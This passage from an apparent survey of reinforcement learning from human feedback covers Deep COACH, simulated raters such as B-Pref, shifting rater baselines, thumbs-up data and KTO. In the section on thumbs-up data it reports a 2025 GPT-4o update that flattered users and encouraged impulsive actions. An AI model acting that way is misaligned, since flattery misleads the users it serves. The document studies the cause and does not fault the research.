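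Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use a standard correction in their neural-network version, Deep COACH. They record how likely each action was when the agent took it, and multiply its effect by

current probability / probability at the time

In the example, the ratio for a2 is 1, so its outdated praise still counts in full. The correction affects a2 by reweighting the other actions' scores. If the buffer contains ten scores in the old proportions, a1's eight scores each count an eighth as much as before, and a3's single score of +8.4 counts eight times as much. The table shows the average effect on the strength of a2.

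| Feedback used for training | Average change in strength of a2 |
|---|---|
| New scores for the current learner | −0.26 |
| Ten stored scores, uncorrected | +0.44 |
| Ten stored scores, corrected | −0.26 |
| The same, but with the score for a3 missing | +0.41 |

When the record is complete, the correction gives exactly the right answer because the old baseline cancels as before. But if the trainer looked away when the agent tried a3, the outdated praise for a2 leads the agent to choose a2.

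Deep COACH is likely to have such gaps. Its agent always takes the most probable action, so the buffer often contains only one action for a given state. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the theory, but they accept it because a trainer finds it hard to judge an agent that keeps switching between actions.

Even a complete record isn't enough to correct all outdated feedback. A trainer might praise a clumsy robot for putting a cup down early, because the robot would otherwise have dropped it. That praise is out of date once the robot can carry cups safely, but this can't be detected from any ratio of probabilities.

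Deep COACH has two more features that limit the problem. It stores short windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a piece of feedback, so it doesn't replay long stretches that nobody judged. It also adds a strong bonus for keeping the probabilities of different actions close together. The bonus makes the agent respond visibly after only a few scores and keeps the old and new probabilities from drifting far apart.

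The researchers tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, where the agent's only input was the image on the screen. One task was to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and the other was to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than a hundred scores. Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed, and it stopped frequently on patrol. Both sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates, but in some trials Deep TAMER did not.

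The original COACH, with a simpler policy, failed at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did. As in the robot study, the trainers were authors of the paper. Only two took part, and they ran five trials of the first task and three of the second.

### Why average scores hide progress

Designers often plot the average score to see whether training is working. If raters report advantages over the current policy, this plot is useless. The average advantage in any state is

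Σ π(a|s) A(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

In the first worked example, ten typical choices by the poor learner earn nine scores of −0.6 and one of +5.4. Ten typical choices by the good learner earn nine scores of +0.4 and one of −3.6. Both sets add up to zero, although the policy's value has risen from 0.6 to 9.6.

The plot is more confusing when the rater's expectations are out of date, because the average score then measures how far the learner has improved since the rater last updated their expectations. If the rater still judges the good learner by the poor one's standard, the average is 9.6 − 0.6 = +9. As the rater gets used to the better behaviour, the average falls back to zero, and a designer might mistakenly conclude that the learner is getting worse.

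The spread of the scores doesn't help either. It shrinks whether a learner settles on the best action or the worst one, since an agent that always does the same thing is never better or worse than usual.

People don't report exact advantages. They kept praising Ho's dogs even when the dogs behaved perfectly, for example. The average of real feedback therefore probably contains some information about quality, but the designer can't tell how much. Arumugam and colleagues avoided this problem by recording a separate task reward that the agent never saw. In the gold block task, this reward was +200 for reaching the block and −1 for each step.

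They also found that trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved. But the amount of feedback is an unreliable measure of progress, because trainers who have given up also give less. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

### Recent methods for live feedback

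*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) deals with raters' changing standards by turning scores into comparisons. It builds on GUIDE, an earlier method that adds live human scores to the task's reward and trains a model to predict the scores once the person has left. Ji and Chen suspected that raters reward exploration early on but expect purposeful behaviour later, and so score the same behaviour differently at different times.

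The method takes ten consecutive scores at a time, covering about five seconds, and compares every pair of behaviours in that window, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these comparisons as it would from ordinary human choices.

If the rater's baseline stays the same for five seconds, it cancels out when ratings from that period are compared, as it does in a direct choice. In the worked example, comparing a2 with a1 early on (+5.4 against −0.6) and a3 with a2 later (+0.4 against −3.6) gives the correct order. The baseline cancels less reliably when the agent moves between easy and difficult situations within the five seconds, because the baseline may change too.

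Ji and Chen used scores that 50 people had given in three games. They report that the method beat score prediction when a person's feedback was good. A second version combines many people's reward models by voting. It worked for a wider range of raters and beat expert-designed rewards in the more complex games.

Their evidence that standards shift is weaker. They plotted similar behaviours close together, coloured them by score and found no clear pattern in two of the three games. Random errors would produce the same picture. To show a shift, they would need to compare early and late scores for the same behaviour.

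Other recent work still assumes a fixed standard. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise, a method that treats each piece of feedback as a vote on whether an action is right. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give its formula for the probability that the action is right:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

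C is the probability that a trainer's feedback is correct, and Δ is the number of positive votes minus the number of negative ones. Suppose C is 0.8, and trainers praise a mediocre action ten times while the learner is poor and criticise it five times once the learner has improved. Δ is then 5, and the formula gives a probability above 99.9% that the mediocre action is right, because it counts the early praise for progress as evidence that the action is correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future algorithm might work out which kind of feedback a trainer is giving and adapt to it.

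Some robotics researchers avoid scores by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) has the robot imitate either its own current action or a recorded one, whichever has the higher estimated value. The values are estimated from what followed each action in the record, including human interventions, instead of what would follow under the robot's current policy. Starting from 20 demonstrations, the robot reached 99% success at picking up and inserting a USB plug within 30 minutes, while an earlier method took about five hours.

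Such systems still need a way to detect when the robot has succeeded. Designers usually train an image classifier for this in advance and then leave it unchanged. *EvoHIL* (2026) points out that the classifier can make mistakes when appearances change, and that an operator's later confirmations of success reveal these mistakes but don't correct them. Whether the plug is in the socket doesn't depend on what the operator expected, so in this case the classifier should learn from the newer feedback.

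## Simulated raters and what they assume

MacGlashan and colleagues could run each part of their grid experiment 99 times because a program gave the feedback. Researchers often use simulated raters like this to develop methods that will eventually learn from people. But a program needs an explicit rule for judging behaviour, so whoever writes it has to decide whether the rule compares behaviour to a baseline and, if so, which one.

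### Why researchers replace people

The most obvious reason to simulate raters is the time human raters would need. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for methods that learn from choices between clips. On its robot-arm tasks, a learner could receive up to 20,000 choices per run, and the researchers repeated each run ten times. If a person took ten seconds per choice, testing one method on one task with one kind of rater would take about 560 hours.

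Simulated raters also make results easier to reproduce, because another team can run the same program but can't recruit the same people in the same mood. They also let the researcher write the true reward function, hide it from the learner, and use it at the end to measure how well the learner behaves. This isn't possible with real people, because nobody has access to the true reward function.

Testing a learning method with simulated raters can be circular. If the program produces labels by the same rule that the method assumes, the method will look good even if people don't follow that rule.

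### Labels that fit the learner

Knox and colleagues' simulations on 100 variants of the delivery task illustrate the problem, because each learner received choices generated by the preference model it assumed. The maps had 15 to 150 cells, and both simulated raters judged the same pairs of three-move clips. The table shows on how many of the 100 maps each learner reached near-optimal driving.

| Comparisons per map | Regret learner | Partial return learner | Neither |
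|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 39 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 22 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 2 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 1 |

The regret learner's scores were significantly better at every size except the smallest. But the partial return learner also looks successful when judged alone, since it mastered 91 maps. Each learner had the correct formula for how its simulated raters chose, so neither result is evidence of how people choose.

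Knox and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that each learner was trained on choices generated by the other's rule. Both did worse than with their own labels, and the regret learner was less robust to the mismatch. Knox and colleagues don't consider this worrying, because people don't seem to choose by partial return. But people in the delivery study didn't follow regret exactly either, so some loss from mismatch is likely in practice.

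Failures in these simulations can be more informative than successes, because a method that fails when its own assumption is true will probably fail with people too, unless their choices contain information that the simulated ones lack. In another test, each map had a safe exit worth 50 points and some risky exits with an equal chance of winning 1,000 or losing 50, which makes a risky exit worth 475 on average. The regret learner succeeded on all ten maps. The partial return learner failed on all of them, even though it had 3,000 comparisons and the right formula for how the simulated raters chose. This is probably the gap that Knox and colleagues proved for raters who never make mistakes, since a simulated rater almost never errs when outcomes differ by 100 points or more.

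The choice of simulated rater can also affect practical decisions based on an experiment, such as how long clips should be. When error-free raters followed partial return, longer clips clearly helped the learner, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between clip length and success. The correlation was only 0.25, and not statistically significant, when they followed regret.

### How B-Pref produces a choice

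B-Pref calculates each label from the true rewards in the two clips:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a minimum, the rater skips the pair.
2. If the totals are close enough, the rater calls the clips equal.
3. Otherwise, the rater chooses one at random, using the logistic function of β times the difference in their totals. The totals can give more weight to later steps.
4. With probability ε, the program reverses the choice.

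Lee and colleagues used these steps to define an error-free rater and five others, each with one departure from it.

| Rater | What it does |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the larger total |
| Stoc | Chooses at random by the logistic rule, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its choices |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Reports a tie when the totals are close |
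| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next |

The settings are round numbers, not estimates from human choices, and their effects depend on the task. With β = 1, Stoc picks the better clip 62% of the time if the clips' total rewards differ by 0.5, but 99% of the time if they differ by 5, so it makes far more errors in tasks with small rewards.

The Myopic rater is meant to represent someone who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. This rater gives no credit for what is likely to happen after the clip, whereas people in the delivery study almost fully accounted for the van's final position.

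None of the six raters judges a clip against a baseline. They add up its rewards, as in the partial return model. However, Skip and Equal do use a standard that moves with the learner. Their threshold is

(clip length / episode length) × learner's average return × 0.1

The threshold is a tenth of what the learner currently earns in a stretch as long as the clip. Suppose clips last 50 steps and episodes last 1,000. If the learner averages 100 points per episode, the threshold is 0.5, and if it later averages 900, the threshold rises to 4.5. Equal would at first prefer a clip worth 43 to one worth 40, but later call them equal. Skip would at first compare clips worth 2 and 4, but later discard the pair.

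Lee and colleagues introduced the moving threshold because different tasks have rewards of different sizes, not to imitate rising expectations. The threshold affects whether the rater expresses a preference, but never which clip the rater prefers. It also doesn't suit tasks with negative returns. If the average clip has a return of −3, the threshold is −0.3. Skip would then discard most pairs, and Equal would never report a tie, because the size of the difference between two returns can't be less than a negative number.

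They tested two learning methods with these raters. Both often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, which can give wrong labels. On a task with a four-legged robot, labels from Skip and Equal were more useful than perfect labels from Oracle. *RIME* (2024), which later developed a method for noisy preferences, defines its scripted raters in the same way, including the moving threshold for ties.

### Turning returns into ratings

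*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates ratings from 1 to 10 as well as choices. The researchers trained expert agents and, for each dataset, collected 10,000 clips from different stages of training. They calculated each clip's discounted return, divided the range of returns into ten bands of equal width, and rated each clip by its band, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest.

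Suppose the returns in the reference set run from 0 to 200. Each band is 20 wide, so a clip that returns 130 gets a 7. The standard is fixed, because the rating depends on the clip and the reference set but not on the learner's current behaviour. The software can also update the bands during training, which makes the standard change as the learner does. If the learner improves until returns run from 0 to 400, each band becomes 40 wide and the same clip gets a 4.

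This resembles half of Parducci's theory of ratings. A clip's band depends on where it falls between the worst and best examples, but not on how it ranks among the other clips.

The simulated choices are easier than many that people face, because the researchers left out pairs whose returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. To represent human error, they added random noise to the ratings or to the rewards behind the choices. The noise mostly reverses choices between similar clips. They acknowledge that it may underestimate errors from misclicks or misunderstandings, and suggest fitting it to human experiments.

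They also explored a rater that judges a clip by how far it falls short of an expert. The formula is the one for regret in deterministic tasks, except that it uses the expert's values instead of the optimal ones and discounts later rewards if the task requires it. The baseline stays fixed as the learner improves because the expert doesn't change. They justify this rater by citing work by MacGlashan, Knox, Jeon and their colleagues together for the claim that people rate relative to their expectations. But the formula matches only the regret hypothesis, and only if the expert is optimal.

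In many of the simulated running tasks, the expert's value is about the same at the start and end of a clip unless the robot fails badly. The shortfall then depends almost entirely on the clip's return, and the two kinds of rater give nearly the same ratings, so a test on these tasks couldn't reveal much about whether the baseline matters. The main experiments use return. The researchers expect the shortfall to be more useful where rewards are rare, because most clips there would have a return of zero whether or not the agent made progress.

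### Benchmarks in current use

Recent papers still use many of the same tasks. B-Pref took two of its four tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses five Meta-World tasks, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses one alongside walking, swimming and driving tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines Meta-World with D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for training agents without further practice.

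For language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses 202,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, and replaces human raters with an AI model. As in the other benchmarks, the simulated rater chooses by comparing two numbers.

| Simulated rater | What it compares | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| B-Pref, choices | Total rewards of two clips | None |
| B-Pref, skips and ties | Total rewards with a threshold | Moves with the learner's average return |
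| Ratings from 1 to 10 | Return with a reference set | Fixed, unless the designer updates the bands |
| Shortfall from an expert | Clip with the expert's expected result | Fixed |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Learned rewards of two answers | None in the choice formula |

### A rater with a moving baseline

A designer who wants to know whether a method can cope with rising expectations needs a rater whose scores change for that reason. A simple procedure is enough:

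1. Choose a starting baseline and a step size between 0 and 1.
2. After each episode, report the return minus the baseline.
3. Move the baseline towards the return by the step size times the difference between them.
4. Keep the actual return hidden from the learner, and use it to measure progress.

Suppose the learner's returns are 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6, the baseline starts at 0, and the step size is one half. The last column shows the scores if the baseline starts at 10 instead.

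| Episode | Return | Baseline before scoring | Score | Score with a starting baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

Once the learner performs steadily, the praise it receives halves with each episode. If its return then falls to 4, it scores about −1.6, although the same return earned +3 in the second episode. A rater whose baseline starts high would criticise the first two episodes, even though the learner is improving. A step size of 0 keeps the baseline fixed, while with a step size of 1 the rater compares each episode only with the previous one.

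This simulated rater is illustrative and wasn't fitted to human data. Its praise fades to nothing, whereas participants in Ho's experiments still praised the correct steps of a dog that had been perfect for days. Some praise would last if the rater subtracted only part of the baseline. If it subtracted half, for example, the score for a steady return of 6 would settle at 3. Neither version explains why participants in the dog-training experiment criticised a dog that kept taking the same long route, because a steady positive return never produces criticism when the baseline starts at 0.

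The procedure also assumes that episodes are equally difficult. If some start much closer to the goal than others, the scores will partly reflect the starting position. A separate baseline for each starting position would avoid this.

If the rater chooses between two episodes at the same moment, the moving baseline cancels, as before. To test a method that learns from such choices, the designer has to change something that doesn't cancel, such as what the rater expects to happen after each clip.

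### AI models as raters

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* simulates human choices with a reward model built on Google's large language model Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scores two answers R₁ and R₂, and a program chooses the first with probability logistic(R₁ − R₂). The models under test are much smaller. The paper argues that the simulated choices are therefore more complex than these models, which makes the results more likely to carry over to people.

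A learned reward is probably closer to human opinion than a formula someone wrote for a game. But the choice still comes from the logistic rule, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability of choosing either answer. If the reward model scores each answer separately, as reward models usually do, its scores can't depend on the other answer or on the previous pair. The people who provided the training data may have had expectations that changed over time, but the simulator can reproduce their effects only if the prompt and answer contain some trace of them.

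*Preference VLM* combines human feedback with preferences from a vision-language model, which processes images and text. It reports results at least as good as those of PEBBLE, an established method for learning from choices, with half as many annotations. This suggests that the model's judgements help on robot-arm tasks, but it doesn't show whether they depend on context the way people's do.

A general-purpose language model could respond to more context than either of these, because the designer can put a reference answer, earlier items or a description of the author in its instructions. Whether its scores shift as people's do is a separate question from whether it usually agrees with them. Suppose people and two AI raters score the same answer, first alone and then after seeing an excellent reference:

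| Rater | Score alone | Score after the reference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 5 |
| AI rater A | 7 | 7 |
| AI rater B | 8 | 6 |

Suppose simulated rater A matches human scores perfectly when no reference is shown, but not when one is. Rater B always scores one point too high, but adding a reference shifts its scores by the same amount as people's. A designer who wants to simulate the effect of a reference should choose B, although A would do better on an ordinary test of agreement without references.

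The cause of a shift in scores also matters. A reference answer to the same question may lower a score by revealing a mistake, even if the rater's standard stays the same. An excellent answer to a different question would raise the standard without revealing the answer to the question being scored.

Describing the author to an AI rater can also raise or lower its scores. If the rater expects less from a beginner and judges relative to that expectation, it should score a text higher when the author is described as a beginner. It will score the text lower if it treats the description as evidence of poor quality. To find out whether the AI responds as people do, the designer would need to show people the same descriptions and compare the direction and size of the shift in scores.

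A model that scores each answer in a new conversation has no earlier answers to compare it with, so it can't reproduce how a person's standards change during a session. To test whether earlier answers affect the scores, the designer could keep them in the conversation and place the same test answer after a series of good or poor ones. Each kind of context needs its own test, because a model's scores might change with one kind but not another.

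### Checking a simulated rater against people

Some recent papers include a small test with human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained its method on both scripted and human labels. The human labels for the walking tasks came from earlier work, and four people without a robotics background provided the rest. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Two robot-arm tasks have exactly the same scripted score and spread, which may be a copying error, so the averages need some caution.

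Similar final scores don't show that the program and the people made similar choices, because a method may succeed with either set of labels if the task is easy. The check also covers only one method. Benchmarks are used to compare methods, and a simulated rater might favour some methods over others.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) used human feedback to compare its own method with PEBBLE. Five volunteers answered a total of 400 questions about clips of a robot arm opening a window. The paper's method learned faster than PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few labels. However, the researchers displayed each clip's total reward above it. They meant this only as a rough guide, since people don't judge by total reward alone. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that displaying such figures makes people follow them much more often, so the volunteers may have chosen more like a scripted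 rater than they would have without the figures.

A stronger check would start by showing people and the simulated rater the same clips, without any figures, and measuring how well the simulated rater predicts choices the designer did not use to tune it. With 75% agreement, the margin of error is about four percentage points for 400 independent choices and about twelve for 50. Real margins are wider because each person makes several choices. The designer should also ask some people the same questions twice, since a simulated rater can't be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do.

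The designer can test the baseline by showing different people the same clip after different histories. Suppose one group has watched a learner whose typical return is 2, another has watched one whose typical return is 5, and the first group scores the clip 3 points higher. Each extra point of baseline then lowers the score by 1. If an extra point of return raises the score by 2 when the history is the same, people subtract about half of the baseline, and the designer can set the simulated rater to do the same. With scores as spread out as in the dog-training experiment, about 20 people per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as 20 points on the slider.

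Comparing early and late scores in the data Ji and Chen used could give a first estimate. Sessions lasted five minutes for a bowling game and ten minutes for the two other games. Ji and Chen separately analysed the 15 people with the best cognitive test scores. A simulated rater fitted only to that group might be more consistent than typical users.

The final step is to train at least two methods with human labels and check whether they rank in the same order as with simulated labels. Measuring the quality of the learned reward is not enough, because *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agent performed. A simulated rater's accuracy on individual labels also may not show whether it ranks the methods correctly.

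## Ratings and comparisons in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on human judgements usually show a rater two complete answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices:

P(answer 1 over answer 2) = logistic(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. This method partly protects against the effect of raters' expectations, but many chatbots also collect thumbs-up ratings, which lack that protection.

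### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose a rater expects an answer worth b and judges each answer by how far it exceeds b. For two answers worth r₁ and r₂, the difference between the judgements is (r₁ − b) − (r₂ − b) = r₁ − r₂. The expectation cancels, so the result does not depend on b, even if b changes from one comparison to the next.

A baseline of optimal behaviour also cancels out when raters compare two answers to a one-off question. Both answers start from the same prompt, both are complete, and adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return give the same predictions under these conditions. A developer who collects only such comparisons doesn't need to know which of the two models raters follow.

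The baseline cancels only if the rater holds both answers to the same standard. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of messages that encourage healthy behaviour, participants changed their preferences among messages after learning how each had been generated, regardless of their earlier helpfulness ratings. The paper's explanation is that a description such as "AI with interaction history" raises expectations, so the same message is more likely to disappoint. Suppose message A is worth 6 and message B is worth 5. If the descriptions lead people to expect 6 from A but only 4 from B, A meets expectations while B exceeds them by 1, and people prefer the worse message.

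Cancellation also has a drawback, because comparisons don't show whether either answer was any good. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proves that adding a fixed amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves people's choices and the best policy the same, but can change how much people value each answer. Answers with rewards of 6 and 4 therefore produce the same choices as answers with rewards of −4 and −6.

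### Fine-tuning as learning an advantage

Conversations with several turns raise a question about what the reward model's scores mean. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank several responses to the same conversation so far, then split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. The developers then trained the language model to earn a high score for each response, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They ignored later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because an agent should normally add up rewards over a whole conversation.

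"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" proposes that the scores learned from raters' comparisons are estimates of the optimal advantage rather than of reward. If raters choose by regret, their choices already reflect what each response makes possible later. Choosing the highest-scoring response is then right at every turn, and the developer doesn't need a discount factor.

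Suppose a user's laptop won't start. The chatbot can give a general checklist, which has a reward of 3 and ends the conversation, or ask which light is blinking, which has a reward of 0 but leads to a repair worth 8. The optimal advantages of these responses are −5 and 0, respectively. The same training method would teach the chatbot to give the checklist if raters report rewards, but to ask the question if they report advantages.

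Developers who train on one response at a time can interpret the scores as estimated advantages instead of rewards without changing their code. As Knox and colleagues write in their conference slides, "The algorithm is the same." But the new interpretation is a reason not to add up the scores over a conversation, since adding them makes sense for rewards but can go wrong with estimated advantages.

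The algorithm does change if raters compare excerpts that each contain several responses. With a discount factor of 0, partial return counts only the first response in each excerpt, while the regret model adds up the advantages of all of them. Recovering the reward function behind regret-based choices would be harder, and Knox and colleagues say the method they used for the delivery task may need a significant extension to handle language.

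The slides present it as a hypothesis that annotators choose by regret. Participants in the delivery study could estimate the best route, but a person rating a chatbot has to imagine the best possible replies and what the user would say to them, and may not look that far ahead.

### A thumbs-up has no second answer

A user's thumbs-up for a single answer depends on both the answer's quality and what the user expected of that product, for that prompt, on that date. Because the user rated only one answer, there is no second judgement to cancel out the effect of those expectations.

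Suppose the probability of a thumbs-up is logistic(worth − expectation), which is the formula from Jeon and colleagues with β = 1. A company replaces a model whose answers are worth 5 with one whose answers are worth 7, and users gradually get used to the improvement:

| Model and date | Worth of answers | What users expect | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| New model, first week | 7 | 4 | 95% |
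| New model, six months later | 7 | 7 | 50% |

After six months, the new, better model receives fewer thumbs-ups than the old one did. Someone who compared their answers side by side would still choose the new model's 88% of the time.

The problem gets worse if the company trains a reward model on all of these ratings together. The text of an answer doesn't show what users expected when they read it, so the reward model will tend to score answers as if the writing caused the difference in approval. If most of the data come from the first and last rows, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to the old model's style.

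The company could instead give each user one of the two models at random, without saying which. If all the users expect answers worth 7, the test ranks the models correctly, with the new one getting a thumbs-up 50% of the time and the old one only 12%. But this works only while both groups have the same expectations. Once the old model's users have come to expect answers worth 5, both models get 50%.

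### What developers report about thumbs-up data

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

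OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it doesn't attribute the fault to users' expectations. Feedback could favour such answers even if everyone rated on an absolute scale, and comparisons wouldn't necessarily have prevented the fault either. OpenAI had tested the new model on a small group of users, and their thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Comparing two answers cancels a shared baseline but not a taste for flattery, because one answer can be more flattering than the other.

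*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, describes several other problems with thumbs-up data:

- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict ratings by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then reacted to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions.
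- Thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments.
- Reward models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Different expectations could explain the first problem, but so could real differences in quality or in how readily people click. In a small study, the developers had found that predicted thumbs-ups agreed well with their comparison-based reward model. But citing the problems listed above and a failed experiment, they used these predictions only as an extra score when choosing among sampled answers, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

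*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a heart emoji that users can add to a response, because hearts are plentiful, correlate with long-term satisfaction and are clearly positive. A heart shows that the user liked the response, but not whether it was excellent or just better than the user had expected.

### Do high expectations lower ratings?

The example with falling approval assumes that users mark an answer down when they expected more. An experiment with language models suggests that higher expectations can also raise ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page first described the model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent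 funny acronyms.

Before using the model, people who had seen an inflated description of it rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen a deflated one. After the three tasks, the inflated group's ratings had fallen and the deflated group's had risen, but the inflated group's were still higher. Better answers can't explain this gap, because the inflated group had, by design, weaker models on average. In this study, inflated descriptions led to higher ratings, but they would have led to lower ones if raters had simply subtracted their expectations.

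The changes in ratings look more like judgements made relative to a baseline. People's impressions improved more when the model had met or exceeded their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, did not significantly predict the changes. But participants reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations, so a good mood could have raised both answers. The pattern fits Oliver's model of customer satisfaction, in which expectations raise the starting level and disappointment then lowers it.

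*Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found a much weaker relationship in a study of search with chatbots. The share of prompts for which the chatbot exceeded expectations had a rank correlation of 0.17 with satisfaction over the whole session.

These results concern impressions of a model or a session, and thumbs-ups on single answers could follow a different pattern. No published experiment seems to have shown the same answer to users with different expectations and counted the thumbs-ups, or followed the same users for months while a model improved. The numerical case above therefore shows what could happen, but we don't know how often it does.

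A developer also can't easily fill the gap by predicting what users expect. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), users stated an average of 2.91 expectations, and the best language model predicted only about 40% of them, even when it could list far more expectations than users had stated. Models were better at predicting what users wanted from the layout than at predicting practical or compliance requirements. These expectations were about what an answer should contain, and the level of quality a user expects may be even harder to predict.

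### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Some training methods have their own baseline. A program calculates it from the model's outputs, so the developer knows exactly what it is, but it may be unrelated to what the rater expected.

Ethayarajh and colleagues took theirs from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss typically weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) applies the idea to single answers that carry a label of desirable or undesirable. It first calculates how much more likely the answer y has become during training:

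r = log(probability of y under the current model / probability of y under the original model)

The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers that the current model would itself give. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

- λ_D × [1 − logistic(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable answer
- λ_U × [1 − logistic(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable answer

where β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs set how much each kind of answer counts.

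Suppose β and both λs are 1, r is 1 for a desirable answer, and z₀ is 0.2. The loss is 1 − logistic(0.8) = 0.31. If training raises r to 2 and leaves z₀ unchanged, the loss falls to 0.14. If a cruder change raises r to 2 but also raises z₀ to 1.2, the loss stays at 0.31. The model has to learn what makes this answer desirable, because a general shift away from the original model doesn't reduce the loss.

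Sampling enough answers to calculate z₀ exactly would be slow. KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. All the examples in the batch share this estimate, so it can't represent what a particular user expected of a particular prompt. It also doesn't correct the labels, so in the thumbs-up example, KTO would train on the old model's 73% approval and the new model's 50%.

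Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise the difference between the two baselines. They suggest that a person's own reference point would also be biased, towards answers the person had recently judged. They also say that people almost certainly value text differently from how they value money in gambles.

Removing z₀ lowered the model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 on mathematics problems and from 52.6 to 49.0 on difficult reasoning tasks, but made almost no difference on two other tests. This is evidence that the baseline helps the algorithm, but it doesn't show that raters use a similar baseline. The experiments also provide little evidence about real thumbs-up ratings, because the researchers mostly made their labels from comparisons, marking the preferred answer as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable. Any baseline that both answers shared had already cancelled out when the rater chose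 between them.

KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also has a reference point, the rejected answer. *Humanline* (2025) extends this view to two reinforcement learning methods. It argues that all four methods contain a model of human value from prospect theory, but differ in the shape of the value function and in how they construct the reference point. This classifies the formulas but does not show which reference point real users have.

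### Subtracting the group's average

One of those reinforcement learning methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. As *RePO* (2025) sets out, the advantage of answer i is then

A(i) = (R(i) − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

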